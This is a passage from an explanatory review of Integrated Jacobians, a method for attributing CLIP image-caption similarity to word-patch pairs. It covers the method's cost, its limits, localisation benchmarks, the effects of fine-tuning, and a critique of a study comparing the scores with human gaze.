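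One backward pass gives the slopes of one embedding dimension at one point. With K dimensions and N points, each encoder needs K × N backward passes, regardless of the number of word-patch pairs. The number of points needed depends heavily on the layer. In one sentence encoder, Möller and colleagues found that 50 points at layer nine gave an average error of 0.005 in the total, but they needed 1,000 points at layer seven to reach 0.002. Below layer seven, the errors had not begun to converge even at 2,500 points. The CLIP experiments therefore score the second-last hidden layer of each encoder, with 50 points.

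### What the table leaves out

The double integral splits into two parts only because neither encoder receives the other's input. In a model that mixes image and text inside the network, the slopes with respect to the image depend on the caption. If such a model is smooth, the double integral still sums to the four-output expression, but computing it requires second derivatives at every pair of points, one from each line. ReLU becomes a problem again, as it is for the hinge max(0, a + b − 1.5). No inner product of finitely many embedding dimensions can reproduce the hinge, because the position of its kink in b changes with a.

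The table also has no entries for pairs of words within the caption or pairs of patches within the image. For example, if the output is x₁x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are image features and x₃ is the caption, then at the all-ones input x₁ and x₂ each score 1/2 with x₃. These scores add up to the full output, but you can't tell from them that x₁ and x₂ interact. Similarly, the effect of "not" on "bad" appears only as part of each word's scores with the image. Using a late layer hides more of these interactions, because the numbers at one word's position there also carry information from other words.

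An alternative is to switch patches and words on and off. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this with a game-theoretic index that averages discrete interactions over random settings of the other features. Such an index needs only the model's outputs, so in principle it also works for models that mix their inputs and for pairs within one input.

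### Finding the objects that a caption names

Moeller and colleagues tested the scores on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects. They used only objects that appear once in the image and are mentioned in the caption. This gave about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC, a dataset whose captions come from templates. For each object, they computed the heat map of the words that name it. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box. A second measure, energy, is the share of the positive scores that falls inside the box.

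With OpenAI's original model, which used a transformer as the image encoder, the pointing accuracy was 79.0% on COCO, 72.1% on Flickr30k and 65.0% on HNC, and the median energy on COCO was 72.3%. With OpenAI's ResNet-50 version, a ReLU network, the accuracy on COCO was 76.9%, which confirms that the method works without smoothing.

Other methods for scoring word-patch pairs did much worse on the same OpenAI model. The best of them, Interaction-CAM, was 54.6% accurate on COCO. It is the special case of Integrated Jacobians with zero references and a single path point at the input, so the gap suggests that averaging the slopes matters. InteractionLIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs, reached 34.9%.

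Integrated Jacobians also did best in a test that removed patches in order of their scores, while Interaction-CAM did slightly worse than a random order. The area under the falling similarity curve, where lower is better, was 16.3 for Integrated Jacobians, 20.3 for InteractionLIME, 20.5 for a random order and 21.0 for Interaction-CAM. However, InteractionLIME did slightly better than Integrated Jacobians when words were removed and inserted on a fine-tuned model.

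### Differences between models and the effect of fine-tuning

OpenAI's model located objects better than five later models with comparable transformers but different training data. Moeller and colleagues also fine-tuned each model for five epochs on images and captions from the dataset in question. They used CLIP's ordinary training objective, which rewards matching whole captions to whole images, and gave the models no boxes. The table shows pointing accuracy in per cent.

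| Training data | COCO, original | COCO, fine-tuned | Flickr30k, original | Flickr30k, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 79.0 | 82.9 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 | 48.9 | 56.0 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 | 46.4 | 57.2 |

The results differ widely between objects. In the original LAION model, the average energy was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. Fine-tuning improved the results for most classes, with some of the largest gains for horses, benches and clocks.

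Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original models generalise poorly to images unlike their training data. This is the most likely interpretation, but the test measures the model and the explanation together. Low accuracy can mean that the model has not linked the word to the object, or that the reference terms distort the scores. Fine-tuning could change either, so reporting the reference terms before and after it would help to separate the two causes.

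They also examined about 200 failures with an energy below 20% in each of three models. Around half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. A model can recognise such a scene from any of its objects, so matching whole captions does little to train it to tell the objects apart.

### Negative scores

In images with two named objects, the total score between the words for one object and that object's box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The total score between those words and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, rising to 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. Moeller and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a penalty for mismatches. But a score's sign also depends on the references, since every score is relative to a black image and an empty caption.

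A test with altered captions gives stronger evidence because it measures changes in a score instead of its sign. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each caption with a plausible but wrong one. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, the overall similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score between the replaced word and the original object's box. In the automatically generated HNC captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases but the score in only 74.1%.

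### Comparison with human gaze

Altmann and Kamide reported in 1999 that people who hear "the boy will eat" while looking at a scene tend to look at a cake before anyone mentions it. After "the boy will move", they look at several movable objects instead. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026), Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó tested whether CLIP's word-patch scores follow the same pattern. Padó is also one of the developers of Integrated Jacobians.

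They used the 18 original images, each with a person and four objects. Each image had two sentences, one with a verb that fits only the target object, such as "eat", and one with a verb that fits all four objects. For each position in the sentence, they added up the scores of all the words so far, set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. The target preference is the target's score minus the average score of everything else they had marked with a box in the scene.

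Before the sentence named the target, the preference was higher after the restrictive verb in all four CLIP models, by 0.227 to 0.318 (p ≤ 0.011 in each). Across the models, this difference fell from 0.267 before the noun to 0.033 at the noun. The decline was significant in the pooled analysis (p = 0.005) but in only one individual model. A comparison that used only the text encoder, with written labels for the objects, found a weak, nonsignificant effect (p = 0.081).

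The result depends on how one treats the negative scores. With the raw scores, no model showed a significant effect, and in three of the four the difference before the noun had the wrong sign. Shankar and colleagues tried four treatments on the same 18 images and based their main results on the one that worked best, so the p-values are probably too optimistic. They also removed an unfavourable case by excluding a fifth model because it gave the target a negative score at the verb, which they suspect was due to a technical fault.

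Another problem is that they encoded the complete sentence, including the target's name. CLIP takes the caption's embedding from the final position, which draws on every word, so the slope in "eat" can depend on "cake". They argue that later words can't influence earlier ones, because CLIP's text encoder lets each word draw only on the words before it, but this doesn't stop later words from affecting the slope. Encoding each partial sentence separately would remove this risk.

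Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that even without such a leak, the scores might reflect only a learned association between "eat" and cakes. The original experiment does not rule this out for people either, because it varied only the verb. Shankar and colleagues suggest keeping the verb and changing who performs the action, or showing two edible objects, only one of which is strongly associated with "eat".
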